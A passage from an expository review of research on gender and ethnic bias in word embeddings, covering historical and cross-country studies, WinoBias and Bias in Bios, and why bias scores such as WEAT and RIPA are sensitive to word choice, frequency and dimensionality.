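Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers in the United States judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings correlated moderately with the occupations' positions on the line from *he* to *she* (rank correlation 0.51). The occupations at the female end were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*, and those at the male end were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*. Most readers will recognise the female list as a stereotype, but the male list is more mixed and includes *protege*, which is hardly an occupation.

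At least half of the crowd raters considered 72 of the embedding's 150 analogy pairs appropriate, such as *sister* and *brother*, and 29 stereotyped, such as *cupcakes* and *pizzas*.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, combined the crowd's ratings and the employment figures in one analysis. They scored each occupation by Relative Norm Distance, which here measures how much closer it is to the average of the female words than to the average of the male words. In the Google News vectors, women's share of an occupation explained 46% of the variation in this score. Occupations with about as many women as men had scores close to zero, so the score reflects the size of the imbalance as well as its direction.

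For the occupations that the crowd had also rated, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the scores, and the employment figures explained 41%. When the team put both into one regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the employment figures added nothing significant. When the embedding placed an occupation further towards women than the employment figures predicted, the crowd tended to do the same, with a correlation of 0.65.

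This is the best evidence in these studies that the vectors contain stereotypes as well as facts about employment, but it isn't conclusive. A regression of this kind favours whichever predictor has less noise, and Garg and colleagues had to match census categories to single words by hand, which adds noise to the employment figures. They also caution that crowd workers may not represent the American population. Still, the correlation in the residuals is hard to explain if the vectors record only who does which job.

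There is less evidence on ethnicity than on gender. Garg and colleagues represented each group by 20 surnames. The occupations closest to Hispanic surnames included *housekeeper*, *mason* and *janitor*, while those closest to Asian surnames included *professor*, *physicist* and *scientist*. The scores for both groups were significantly related to census figures, though the relationship was weaker for Asian surnames. The occupation closest to White surnames was *smith*, itself a surname, and the team left it out of their regressions.

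They also had to leave out Black Americans, because their surname procedure gave nearly the same list of names for Black and White Americans. The results on Black Americans in this group of studies therefore come mainly from first names. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried a line from *whites* to *minorities* in the Google News vectors. The occupations nearest the *whites* end included *parliamentarian*, *legislator* and *lawyer*, and those nearest the *minorities* end were *butler*, *footballer*, *socialite* and *crooner*. They offer this as an illustration and did not have crowd workers rate it.

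### A century of American text

If an embedding reflects the text it was trained on, embeddings of older text should reflect older attitudes. Garg and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had trained separately on books and other American texts from each decade of the twentieth century.

Scores from different decades can be compared only if a score means the same thing in each. Otherwise a score could fall because different kinds of text survive, even if the portrayal of women hasn't changed. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the occupations' scores were significantly correlated with the share of women in them, and the relationship stayed nearly the same. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12% of workers were women, whichever decade the text came from. On average the scores leaned male throughout, but the lean shrank steadily from the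 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

There is no census data for adjectives, so the team compared the adjectives' scores with two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women. The scores from 1970s and 1990s text correlated significantly with the ratings from the same period. Nobody had collected such ratings for earlier decades, so the results for those decades depend on the assumption that the method works equally well on older text.

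The adjectives closest to words for women in 1910 included *charming*, *placid* and *delicate*. By 1990 the list included *maternal*, *caring* and *emotional*, so the stereotype had mostly changed rather than disappeared. Words for intelligence, such as *logical*, moved closer to words for women over the century, especially after the 1960s. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

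The team also compared whole decades by correlating the scores of all the adjectives. For gender, neighbouring decades were usually similar, but the scores changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, which the team connects with the women's movement. The scores for Asian surnames changed sharply twice, in the 1960s, when a new law increased immigration from Asia, and in the 1980s, when a second generation was growing up. In 1910 the adjectives closest to these surnames included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel*, and in 1990 they included *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive*. The surnames were mostly Chinese, so "Asian" has a narrower meaning here than usual.

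The timing fits the history, but much else was happening in the 1960s, and Garg and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, not as a test of causes. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single word. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. But in the Google News vectors, it is still more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is.

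These associations can be hard to interpret, as a test on the *New York Times* shows. Researchers trained vectors on the newspaper's articles from 1988 to 2005, in three-year windows, and measured how close words for terrorism were to words for Islam, such as *mosque*, and to words for Christianity, such as *church*. The words for Islam were closer throughout, and the difference grew after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Prejudice among journalists could produce that pattern, but so could straightforward reporting of the attacks, the people who carried them out and the mosques that the police then investigated.

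### Comparing places

Other researchers have compared places instead of periods. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) used English-language tweets from 2018 to train a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries, each of the 50 US states, and Washington, D.C. For each place, they measured how far themed lists of words, such as words about government or childcare, leaned towards female words, then compared the results with official statistics on differences between women and men.

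Across countries, the gap in political power between women and men tended to be smaller where words about government leaned more towards women. The lean of these words explained 28% of the variation in a standard index of women's political empowerment. Within the United States, the strongest result involved words like *dangerous* and *toxic*. In states where these words leaned more towards women, women earned less relative to men, and the lean explained 51% of the variation in the pay gap. As a control, the team tried four lists of random words on every statistic, and none explained more than 9% of the variation.

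These correlations are probably too high. The team tried around 200 combinations of word lists and statistics, so some would look good by chance. They also let a program discard words from each list to improve the fit, although it could use data from only a fifth of the places to do so. For the main analysis, they chose the algorithm and the measure that had worked best. When they selected words using all the states, the correlation between threatening words and pay was 0.61 with their preferred version of word2vec but only 0.30 with GloVe. A correlation across 51 places that appears with both algorithms is still some evidence of a relationship, but its size is very uncertain. The international data are also a narrow sample, because in many of the 99 countries the people who tweet in English are not typical of the population.

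Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared word vectors with people's attitudes instead of with official statistics. They measured gender associations in the vectors of 25 languages and the implicit associations of 656,636 people who had taken a psychological test. The associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. This partly supports treating the vectors as a measure of shared attitudes, but it doesn't show whether people learn the stereotype from the language or the language reflects a stereotype they already hold.

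A country can have a high score even if it does well on other measures of equality, because the score measures how sharply a body of text divides certain topics between women and men. The largest of these comparisons, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, applies WEAT to fastText vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and from web text in 75 languages, using translations of the English lists for career and family, maths and liberal arts, and science and arts. It found stronger stereotypes in richer countries, where women often have better access to schooling and health care than elsewhere.

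### Tracing a score back to the articles

All of these studies treat the text as a whole. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out which documents in the text produce the bias score.

Deleting one article and retraining the embedding can't show how much that article affects the score, d, because training starts from random numbers and the score varies slightly from one run to the next. In the study's vectors, d for science and arts averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, and removing a typical article changes it by far less than that. Retraining for every article would also be infeasible, since the main collection had 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

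They therefore estimated the effect of each deletion with a formula. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of smaller tables, one per article. To delete an article on paper, they subtract its table from the total. Training had settled each word's vector at the point where the error is smallest, and the subtraction moves that point slightly. The formula estimates the new position:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ (g_without − g_with)

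Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error at the old position, calculated with and without the article. H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the vector moves. The more steeply the error rises around the old position, the less the vector moves. The general form of this method, which statisticians call an influence function, would need an impossibly large matrix for GloVe. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by holding everything except the word vectors fixed, so that they could update each word separately. Since WEAT depends only on the words in its lists, they needed to update only those of the 32 listed words that occurred in the article before recalculating d.

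To check the estimates, the researchers deleted whole groups of articles and retrained the embeddings five times for each group. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual results but were too small when the stereotype reversed.

Most articles had almost no effect on the score, but a few had a large one. Deleting the 1,000 articles that raised it most, 0.07% of the collection, reversed it, making science words more closely associated with female words than arts words were. Deleting 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. The effect was not specific to GloVe. When word2vec was trained without the 10,000 articles that raised the score most, d fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and the vectors were still about as good at analogies.

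Many of the articles that most influenced the newspaper's WEAT score were about astronomy or contained the word *hers*. *Astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their lists, and a few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector. Because WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, a change to one rare word can shift the whole score. Brunet and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this to manipulate a result. The finding is therefore partly due to a weakness in the test, and it doesn't show that the newspaper's stereotypes came from a thousand bad articles.

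Still, most of the articles changed the score in the direction one would expect. Those that lowered it included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" and several interviews with female doctors and scientists. Those that raised it included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so a search for articles that mention *he* near *physics* would have missed them.

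The team describes the score being raised by articles that don't attack women in science, such as an accurate obituary of a male astronomer or an accurate list of new members. Enough of these articles together produce the same d as a newspaper full of columnists arguing that women can't do physics. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept this consequence. They regard prejudice as a kind of bias that people can recognise only by the harm it does, so no algorithm could identify it from the vectors alone. They used the same arithmetic to estimate the share of people named Taylor who are women and to measure the association of African American names with unpleasantness. The first result can be checked against a census. Results for occupations can be checked against employment figures, which is how Garg and colleagues could estimate how much of the gender association went beyond those figures. There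 are no such figures for how pleasant people called Latoya are, and a score of 1.41 does not describe anything true about them.

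## Why does good task performance not rule bias out?

Engineers usually choose an embedding because it performs well on standard benchmarks or in the application they are building, but a biased embedding can still score well. A badly skewed vector for *nurse*, for example, often doesn't lower an application's accuracy. The mistakes it causes may affect too few test items to change the average, and the stereotype may produce right answers as well as wrong ones. Benchmarks for the vectors themselves barely cover gender or ethnicity.

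### Few test items go against the stereotype

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and 40 of them go against a stereotype, such as sentences about female surgeons. A system gets 95% of the other 960 right but only 50% of the 40. That makes 912 + 20 = 932 correct answers, a score of 93.2%. Closing the 45-point gap would add 18 correct answers and raise the score to 95.0%.

The same arithmetic works for any test set. If a is the accuracy on ordinary items, b the accuracy on items that go against the stereotype, and p the share of such items, then

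overall accuracy = a − p × (a − b)

The gap therefore lowers the overall score by 0.04 × 45 = 1.8 points. With 1,000 items, the margin of error on a score of 93% is about 1.6 points, so a drop this size is easy to dismiss as noise. A system that got all 40 items wrong could still score as high as 96%.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy on the 40 items separately, but somebody has to label them first, and 40 items give a margin of error of about 15 points. Researchers met this problem in coreference resolution. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that over 80% of the entities referred to with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes, the standard data set, are male. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Restricting the test to documents with more women would leave very little to test on.

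### WinoBias

The same team built WinoBias, a test for detecting gender bias. It has 3,160 sentences, each about two people identified only by occupation. Katô and Miyao give the example "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." *He* refers to the physician, and most physicians in the United States are men, so the sentence is pro-stereotypical. Changing *he* to *she* makes it anti-stereotypical. The pronoun still refers to the physician, and a system without gender bias should identify this equally often in both versions.

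To tell who the pronoun refers to in sentences of this first type, the reader needs some knowledge of the world, in this case that a person with too many clients might hire help. In the second type, grammar is enough. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", *him* cannot be the secretary, because the secretary is doing the telling.

For this test, Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from US labour statistics and defined the stereotypical gender of each as the gender of most of its workers. Carpenters (2% women) and salespeople (48% women) are both labelled male, so the labels are only a rough guide to what people believe about an occupation.

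The team tested a system that followed hand-written rules, one that learned from features its designers had chosen, and a neural network that used GloVe vectors and had the best published results at the time. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the half of WinoBias that the team used for development.

| System | OntoNotes | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
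|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| Feature-based | 61.7 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Rule-based | 57.0 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |

All three systems scored higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, by an average of 21.1 points. Their OntoNotes scores do not reveal this gap. The neural system scored highest of the three on OntoNotes, but its gap on type 1 sentences was more than twice that of the feature-based system.

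Zhao and colleagues then retrained the neural system with three changes. They replaced names with placeholders, added a copy of the training texts with the genders swapped, and used debiased word vectors, which have less gender information in words such as *nurse*. The type 1 gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, while the OntoNotes score fell from 67.7 to 66.3. With placeholders already in place, switching to debiased vectors alone cut the gap from 21.3 points to 7.9 but barely changed the OntoNotes score, which went from 66.4 to 66.5. An engineer who looked only at the OntoNotes score would therefore have had little reason to prefer the debiased vectors.

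The scarcity of women in OntoNotes is only part of the explanation. Swapping the genders throughout the OntoNotes development texts lowered the neural system's score by just 0.5 points and the feature-based system's by 1.0. Ordinary text usually has other clues to who *she* is, and the systems mostly followed them. WinoBias sentences are deliberately hard, so a gap of 26.6 points measures how far the system relies on the stereotype when it has little else to go on. It doesn't mean that the system makes that many extra mistakes about women in a news article.

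Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, gave the WinoBias pronoun test to five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, then added the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make. With heavy errors, a Mistral model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.1% on pro-stereotypical sentences and from 78.7% to 67.9% on anti-stereotypical ones. The errors made the model more likely to pick the person whose job stereotypically matched the pronoun's gender. Tests on clean, easy text will therefore tend to understate a bias that matters with messier input.

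### A stereotype can raise the score

In the cases discussed so far, bias lowers the system's score, but too little to notice. Bias can also raise the score, because a stereotype often predicts the right answer when the test data reflect the same stereotype.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a biography belongs to a surgeon or a nurse, and everything in the text except the pronouns leaves the two equally likely. If 85% of the surgeons are men and 90% of the nurses are women, a program that answers "surgeon" for *he* and "nurse" for *she* will be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But it will be wrong about every female surgeon and every male nurse. If the engineer draws the test data from the same source as the training data, as is usual, relying on pronouns will raise the program's test score.

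Results on WinoBias give an idea of how much a test can reward bias. On type 1 sentences, the original neural system scored 76.0 when the sentences were pro-stereotypical and 49.4 when they were anti-stereotypical. The version with all three changes scored 63.9 and 62.8. The average over the two halves hardly changed (62.7 and 63.4). But if nine in ten sentences had matched the stereotype, the original system would have scored roughly 73 and the fairer one roughly 64, so anyone choosing between them on that test would have picked the biased one.

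*Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), is the best-known study of a task closer to hiring. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence, which names the job, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The first averaged the fastText vectors of the words in each biography. The second used a bag of words, which records only which words occur, and the third was a neural network that started from fastText vectors.

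The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the data contained. Across occupations, the classifiers were less likely to recognise people of whichever gender was in the minority. The correlation between the gender gap in recognition rates and women's share of the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

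De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as *he* and *she* to isolate the effect of explicit gender words. The predicted occupation changed for 12.2% of the biographies with the averaged word vectors, 5.5% with the bag of words and 4.6% with the neural network. Both versions of a biography describe the same qualifications, so none of these predictions should have changed.

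Classifiers trained on biographies without names and gendered pronouns had smaller gaps between men and women than those trained on the full text, with roughly the same overall accuracy. This counts against the idea that bias always improves accuracy. It also means that two classifiers with about the same accuracy can treat women quite differently. Some large gaps remained because men's and women's biographies differ in other ways too. A program could still guess the person's gender from the remaining text about two times in three.

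In a newer experiment with the same biographies, a language model's bias score nearly doubled after training while its accuracy barely changed. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, asked a small language model to choose between each person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They measured bias by squaring the gap in recall between men and women for each occupation and averaging the squares. Before any training on biographies, the model was right 83.37% of the time and had a bias score of 10.32. The team then trained models on biographies that earlier versions had written, with a new set for each round. In one series, the model from the fourth such round was right 83.36% of the time, but its bias score was 19.66.

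The model had also changed in other ways, since its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 44.4 to 39.4. The exact size of the increase in bias is uncertain because the bias score moved up and down between rounds in other series. But occupation accuracy, which a developer of this application would check first, changed by no more than a hundredth of a point.

### Benchmarks for the vectors

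Someone who publishes an embedding may have no application to test it in, so they usually use standard benchmarks instead. One is a word-similarity test, which checks whether the cosines between word vectors agree with people's ratings of how alike the words are. The other common benchmark is a set of analogies such as *man is to king as woman is to queen*.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran two similarity tests, RG and WS, and an analogy test on the Google News vectors before and after debiasing. The "hard" debiasing method removes the whole gender component from words that should be neutral, and the "soft" method removes only some of it.

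| Benchmark | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG similarity | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS similarity | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

No benchmark score moved by more than 0.4 points after debiasing, but the hard method reduced the share of generated analogies that most crowd workers considered stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The team saw the stable scores as good news because they show that debiasing leaves the vectors as useful as before. They also mean that nobody could tell from these benchmarks which set of vectors produces about three times as many stereotyped analogies.

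The geometry explains why. In the original vectors, occupations had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two occupations that both lean this much, gender contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, and removing it will rarely change which pairs of words count as most alike. A bias test instead compares a word's closeness to *she* with its closeness to *he*. Hard debiasing makes those two similarities exactly equal for neutral words, so it can take a bias score to zero with almost no effect on a similarity benchmark. (Whether the bias has then really gone is another matter.)

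Similarity tests also take human ratings as the right answers. If the raters share an association, vectors that reproduce it score higher.

Modern embedding models, which give a vector to a whole text, have much broader benchmarks, but these do not reliably predict how a model will behave in hiring either. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested such models on matching freelancers to projects. One model, Arctic Embed, scored 6 to 7 points below some rivals on MTEB, a large collection of general tests, yet it ranked freelancers for project descriptions better than they did. To test fairness, the team made copies of profiles that differed only in gendered wording, such as the masculine or feminine form of a job title. In languages with grammatical gender, models of similar size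 differed markedly in how much the wording affected them, and larger models were not consistently fairer. The profiles were synthetic and the test left out names, so it covers only one way gender could affect a ranking.

### When performance does carry information

Performance and bias are sometimes related. In the WinoBias results of Marcuzzi and colleagues, the more accurate a model was overall, the smaller the gap between its accuracy on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The weakest of the five, a Llama model, got 89.0% of the pro-stereotypical and 59.8% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right, and the strongest, a Qwen model, got 96.7% and 90.0%. This is partly because half of the sentences in WinoBias go against the stereotype, so a model that gets 93.4% right overall, as the Qwen model did, cannot have a gap of more than about 13 points. On a test where only 4% of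 the items go against the stereotype, the same score would allow almost any gap.

The relationship between task performance and bias can also depend on the kind of bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, studied 24 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Models with higher scores on a standard benchmark tended to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but benchmark scores had almost no relation to the size of a model's gender bias (−0.09). Even the results for race and religion mostly reflect which base model the developers started from, because the correlation disappeared among reward models from the same family.

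Task scores are poor evidence about bias, but that doesn't make intrinsic scores better evidence. The rule-based coreference system had the largest gaps on WinoBias, and it used no word vectors. The bag-of-words classifier didn't use them either, but its gaps followed women's share of each occupation almost as closely (0.85) as those of the classifier with averaged fastText vectors (0.86). A WEAT could not have predicted the gaps in the rule-based system or the bag-of-words classifier, because neither had an embedding to test. The neural coreference system improved with debiased vectors, which suggests that vectors can contribute to the problem. But this result compares only two embeddings in one system, so it doesn't show that an embedding with a higher d will generally produce a larger gap.

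## Can a high score be trusted?

A high bias score can come from a stereotype in the training text, but also from the choice of test words, the rarity of those words, or the way training arranges the vectors. To tell these causes apart, researchers change something unrelated to the stereotype, such as the spelling of a word, and check whether the score changes. It often does, although some of the best-known results are much more stable than others.

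### The choice of words

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News vectors with each of the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen. With the pair *she* and *he*, for example, an occupation's score was its cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he*. If the scores reflect a stereotype, the pairs should mostly agree, but only about a quarter of the occupations leaned toward the same gender with all ten. On average, an occupation's score moved by at least one standard deviation in 69% of switches from one pair to another.

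Small changes to the words also changed the results. Measured against *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leaned male but *surgeons* leaned female. Capitalising *gal* and *guy* produced leanings that agreed with the original ones barely more than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Geometry explains much of this. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is very high for an embedding. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two such vectors will give opposite signs to a word pointing in a random direction one time in three.

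Some of these flips are harmless, because a score near zero can change sign with only a small change in value. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested words with a known gender association. For 26 animal names such as *lioness* and *rooster*, the agreement between the score and the animal's sex averaged 0.42. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because *lion* can mean a lion of either sex. For 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that sorts traits such as *assertive* and *compassionate* into masculine and feminine, agreement averaged only 0.17.

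These results are for single pairs, whereas a WEAT usually averages over several words on each side. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested 23 pairs as a set, using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items on a questionnaire agree. Alpha was mostly above 0.7, the usual threshold. This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found, because single pairs are noisy and alpha rises with the number of items, as a longer list averages out much of the noise. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 even if the average correlation between two pairs is only 0.09.

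Averaging can't fix a list that is skewed as a whole. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered the word lists that earlier researchers had used, along with those researchers' reasons for choosing them, and found little guidance on how to choose. According to Du and colleagues, the collection included 178 gender pairs, and the choice among them could greatly change a result.

One remedy is to treat the word list as a sample of all the words the tester might have used. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, resampled both the gender words and the neutral words at random and recalculated direct bias each time, a method called bootstrapping. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on the choice of words. In vectors trained on Reddit forums, the politics forum scored higher than the pictures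 forum, but the gap was small compared with this spread (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by a margin too large for the choice of words to explain (p < 0.001).

### Large scores from small differences

In the earlier example with *engineer* and *nurse*, dividing every association by ten left d at 1.63. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows the extreme case, where each list has only one word. The standard deviation is then always half the size of the difference between the two target words' associations, so d is either 2 or −2 whatever the words are. With *womanly* and *manly* as the attributes, *dog* was more strongly associated with the female word than *cat* was by only 0.001, but d was still 2. The direction of the association also depended on the attributes. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when they were *masculine* and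 *feminine*, but more female when they were *woman* and *man*.

The paper describes such results as highly significant, with p-values of zero. But there are only two ways to split two target words, so with the usual correction the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. A WEAT this small is not worth running. A test with eight or more words per side is much harder to rig, but the problem of scale remains however many words the test uses.

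A tester can solve this problem by reporting the associations themselves and comparing them with those of ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues did this for 48,088 common words and found an average score of −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.053. The invented association of −0.14 for *nurse* would be unusual among these words, but one of −0.014 would not, even though d is 1.63 in both cases.

The score expected by chance should be calculated separately for each embedding, because cosines depend on the number of dimensions. When Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors with different numbers of dimensions on the same Wikipedia articles, both direct bias and the cosines between random words fell towards zero as the number of dimensions increased. The direct bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations is above chance in their 300-dimensional vectors, but would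 be about chance level with 100 dimensions. The ranking of occupations from most male to most female changed much less with the number of dimensions than the scores did, at least from 128 dimensions upwards.

WEAT divides by a standard deviation, so shrinking all the cosines by the same factor doesn't change its score. The score still varies with the number of dimensions in the vectors for other reasons. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec at seven sizes from 20 to 1,000 dimensions. For male and female names with career and family words, the effect size d averaged 1.85 and barely changed (standard deviation 0.04). For European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, it averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.33.

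The fastText vectors scored −0.49 on the career and family test, the reverse of the stereotype. But they averaged only 0.65 for flowers and insects and 0.45 for instruments and weapons, the two control tests that any working embedding should pass easily. The vectors may be poor at capturing the associations that WEAT measures.

### Vector length and RIPA

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* also objects to WEAT's use of cosines. Skip-gram and GloVe fit the dot products of vectors to statistics about which words occur together. The paper therefore calls a word unbiased between *man* and *woman* if its dot products with the two are equal. A cosine divides each dot product by the lengths of the vectors, and a vector's length depends on how common its word is.

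Suppose a word's vector has length 2, the vectors for *man* and *woman* have lengths 5 and 6, and the word's dot product with each is 3. The cosines are 3/10 = 0.30 and 3/12 = 0.25, so WEAT registers a lean of 0.05 towards *man* that isn't in the text. Under the paper's assumptions, this false lean disappears only if *man* and *woman* are equally common.

The paper's proof doesn't fully support its conclusion that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, because unequal vector lengths can hide a real lean as well as create a false one. If the dot product with *woman* were 3.6, both cosines would be 0.30 and WEAT would detect no bias. The proof also assumes that the vectors reproduce the statistics perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the problem is usually small for gender, because words like *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most texts. That is less certain for lists of pleasant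 and unpleasant words.

The proposed replacement is the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

Here x and y are a pair such as *woman* and *man*. RIPA scales the difference between their vectors to length 1 but leaves the vector of w at its original length. For several pairs, the tester instead uses the main direction of all the differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for the gender direction. In skip-gram vectors that fit the text perfectly, RIPA is a constant times log(p(w|x) / p(w|y)), the logarithm of how many times more likely w is to appear near x than near y. A researcher can therefore calculate the expected score from the text and compare it with the score from the vectors.

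The paper compared gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 200 neutral words picked at random, the average size of the association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, so training had not increased it. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450. *Nurse* went from 0.190 on the female side to 1.047, while *doctor*, which also leaned female in the text, went from 0.135 to 0.059. The average for stereotyped words probably rose because training pulls together words that share contexts, even if they seldom occur side by side. The calculation relies on estimates of two constants, so exactly how much training amplified the association is uncertain. But a high score for a stereotyped word can clearly overstate how often the text links that word directly with one gender.

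According to the paper, replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* in RIPA should make a negligible difference. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it, the direction of bias changed for 91 of the 320 occupations (28%). For any given pair, RIPA and the plain difference of cosines nearly always gave the same direction for an occupation (kappa 0.83), so the choice of pair matters more than the choice of formula.

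RIPA also needs words that come in pairs, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out. Some of WEAT's pleasant words, such as *rainbow* and *diploma*, have no natural opposite among the unpleasant ones, so a tester can't use RIPA on the lists from the ethnic-name tests without changing them. RIPA also doesn't provide a p-value. Its inventors think the vectors alone can't supply one, because the chance that an association is a fluke depends on how often the words occurred together in the text.

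### Common and rare words

A word's frequency affects its vector's direction as well as its length. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by shuffling the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words, so that every word occurred as often as before but in random places, leaving no stereotypes in the text. They then trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the shuffled text and scored each word by its average cosine similarity with eight female words minus its average with eight male words.

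The scores should all have been near zero. Instead, the more common a word was, the more male its score was, and the effect was large for words with at least 10,000 occurrences. Embeddings tend to put common words near each other. Because *he* occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and *she* 3.5 million times, common words end up nearer to *he*, even when the text is gibberish.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing *he* from unshuffled text. This makes *he* rarer without changing the kinds of sentence it appears in. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess* in GloVe vectors, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. Frequency also affected ethnic comparisons. Making *european* rarer or more common, while barely changing how often *african*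 appeared, shifted other words' scores between the two. On shuffled text, the similarity between word vectors depended on word frequency with all 78 combinations of training settings that the team tried.

A tester can avoid the problem by counting how often words occur near each other instead of using vectors. Valentini and colleagues recommend dividing a word's probability of appearing near female words by its probability of appearing near male words, then taking the logarithm. On shuffled text, this score skewed slightly male but did not clearly depend on word frequency. However, it is noisy for rare words and registers only words that occur close together. The phrase *male nurse* would also mislead it, just as it makes a simple count class *nurse* as a male word.

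### Names as stand-ins for ethnicity

Tests of ethnic bias are especially prone to this problem because a minority's names are usually rarer than the majority's. Negative words are also rarer than positive ones. Since embeddings group rare words together, an uncommon name can end up closer to the unpleasant words regardless of what people write about those who have it.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained a word2vec model on a mixture of tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each copy they ran a WEAT on European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and averaged the results of five repetitions. They then compared the areas'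 scores with other measures of racial attitudes and with residential segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
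| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

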